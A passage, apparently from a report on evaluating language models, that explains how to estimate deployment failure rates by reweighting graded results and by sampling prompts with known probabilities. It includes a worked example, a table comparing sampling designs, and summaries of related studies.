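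Better simulators are weakening this argument. When Williams and colleagues had a language model invent the tools' responses, a judge mistook the result for the real transcript only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator the original transcript, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services, the rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

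However, they could only use tasks whose code they still had. The Astra simulation had a similar restriction. If recoverable tasks differ from the rest, the simulation has its own covariate shift, which could be corrected with weights based on features such as task length and the tools called. The simulation would still not cover kinds of tasks that are never recoverable.

#### Old graded results

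When graded results are too expensive to replace, or come from a model that is no longer available, an analyst can reweight them to match a new month, country or product without generating or grading anything new. This works best with results from an earlier simulation, because two months of traffic on one service resemble each other far more than either resembles an adversarial test, so the weights stay closer to 1.

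#### Expensive experts

When doctors or lawyers have to read every response, grading 50,000 ordinary conversations isn't feasible. If they have already graded a specialised test, reweighting its results may be the only affordable way to estimate how the model will perform in deployment. If they haven't started grading, the developer can make better use of the experts' time by choosing which deployment prompts they grade.

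### Sampling with known probabilities

A developer with a log of N deployment prompts can deliberately pick risky ones more often and record the probability πᵢ of picking each. The estimated failure rate is

(1/N) · Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

summed over the graded prompts. A prompt with a one-in-ten chance of selection stands for ten prompts in the log. In the earlier notation, each of the n graded prompts has the weight w = n/(Nπᵢ). The formula is the same as for reweighting, but the developer chose the probabilities, so there is no ratio to estimate.

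Suppose the log contains 1,000,000 prompts, and a lightweight screening model flags 20,000 of them as risky. The candidate model fails on 8% of the flagged prompts and 0.04% of the others, for a total of 1,600 + 392 = 1,992 failures, or 0.199% of the log. The developer can grade 10,000 responses.

| Graded, flagged | Graded, unflagged | Each stands for | Expected failures | Standard deviation (points) |
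|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (random sample) | 9,800 | 100 and 100 prompts | 16 + 4 | 0.045 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 10 and 122.5 | 160 + 3 | 0.025 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 4 and 196 | 400 + 2 | 0.029 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 2.2 and 980 | 720 + 0.4 | 0.062 |

The second design is close to the best possible. It is as precise as a random sample of about 32,000 prompts, so it saves about two-thirds of the grading. The last design finds the most failures but gives the least precise estimate, because one failure on an unflagged prompt counts as 980 failures.

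The gain depends on how well the screening model finds failures. Using only the worked example's three categories to select prompts, the best mix would reduce the grading by only a third. A poor screening model makes the estimate less precise but, unlike poor features in a fitted ratio, doesn't bias it, as long as every prompt in the log has some chance of selection.

If OpenAI had drawn its Challenging Prompts with known probabilities and kept a small random sample of other traffic, the same test could have compared models on hard cases and estimated a production failure rate.

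#### Evidence from other fields

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested a related design on deployed classifiers. They divided the data into groups, allocated the graded items in proportion to each group's size, and within each group favoured items where the classifier's scores suggested an error. On handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong 0.99% of the time, 100 items graded this way gave about the same precision as 900 chosen at random.

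The gains were smaller on other datasets. On a breast cancer dataset, choosing items by score without groups did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combined design was 1.65 times as efficient. On another digit dataset, adding groups reduced the benefit of the scores. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove when each part of the design helps, but checking the conditions requires grades that the analyst doesn't yet have.

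Large online services use the same principle. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes a system that measures how often users see certain kinds of content. It samples items in proportion to how many people saw them, sometimes multiplied by a model's score, then divides by the sampling probabilities.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) uses known weights in a security study of add-on packages for AI agents. Only 11.5% of the packages contained scripts, but the study made these 40% of its sample to find more flaws in code. It then gave packages with scripts a weight of 0.115/0.40 = 0.29 and the others 0.885/0.60 = 1.48, and multiplied these by separate weights for the two websites that supplied the packages. The product is exact only if packages with scripts are equally common on both sites. Recording a single selection probability for each package would have avoided that assumption.

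#### Very rare failures

Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for failures too rare to appear in an ordinary simulation. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. A log of 100 million conversations would contain about ten that trigger it. If a screening model flagged 1% of the log, including all ten, the developer could run the candidate on the million flagged conversations and expect about ten failures. A random sample of the other 99 million would be too small to show whether the screening model had missed any.

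*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* also uses known weights, but applies them to many responses to one fixed prompt, whereas the sampling described here determines which prompts to run.

Known sampling probabilities make the weights exact for the prompts in the log, but they don't correct errors from the simulated environment or cover requests that users send only after the new model is released. If traffic changes, the developer can multiply each known weight by an estimated density ratio between new and old traffic. The least-squares fit then has to account only for the change since the log ended, rather than the whole difference between an adversarial test and ordinary use.
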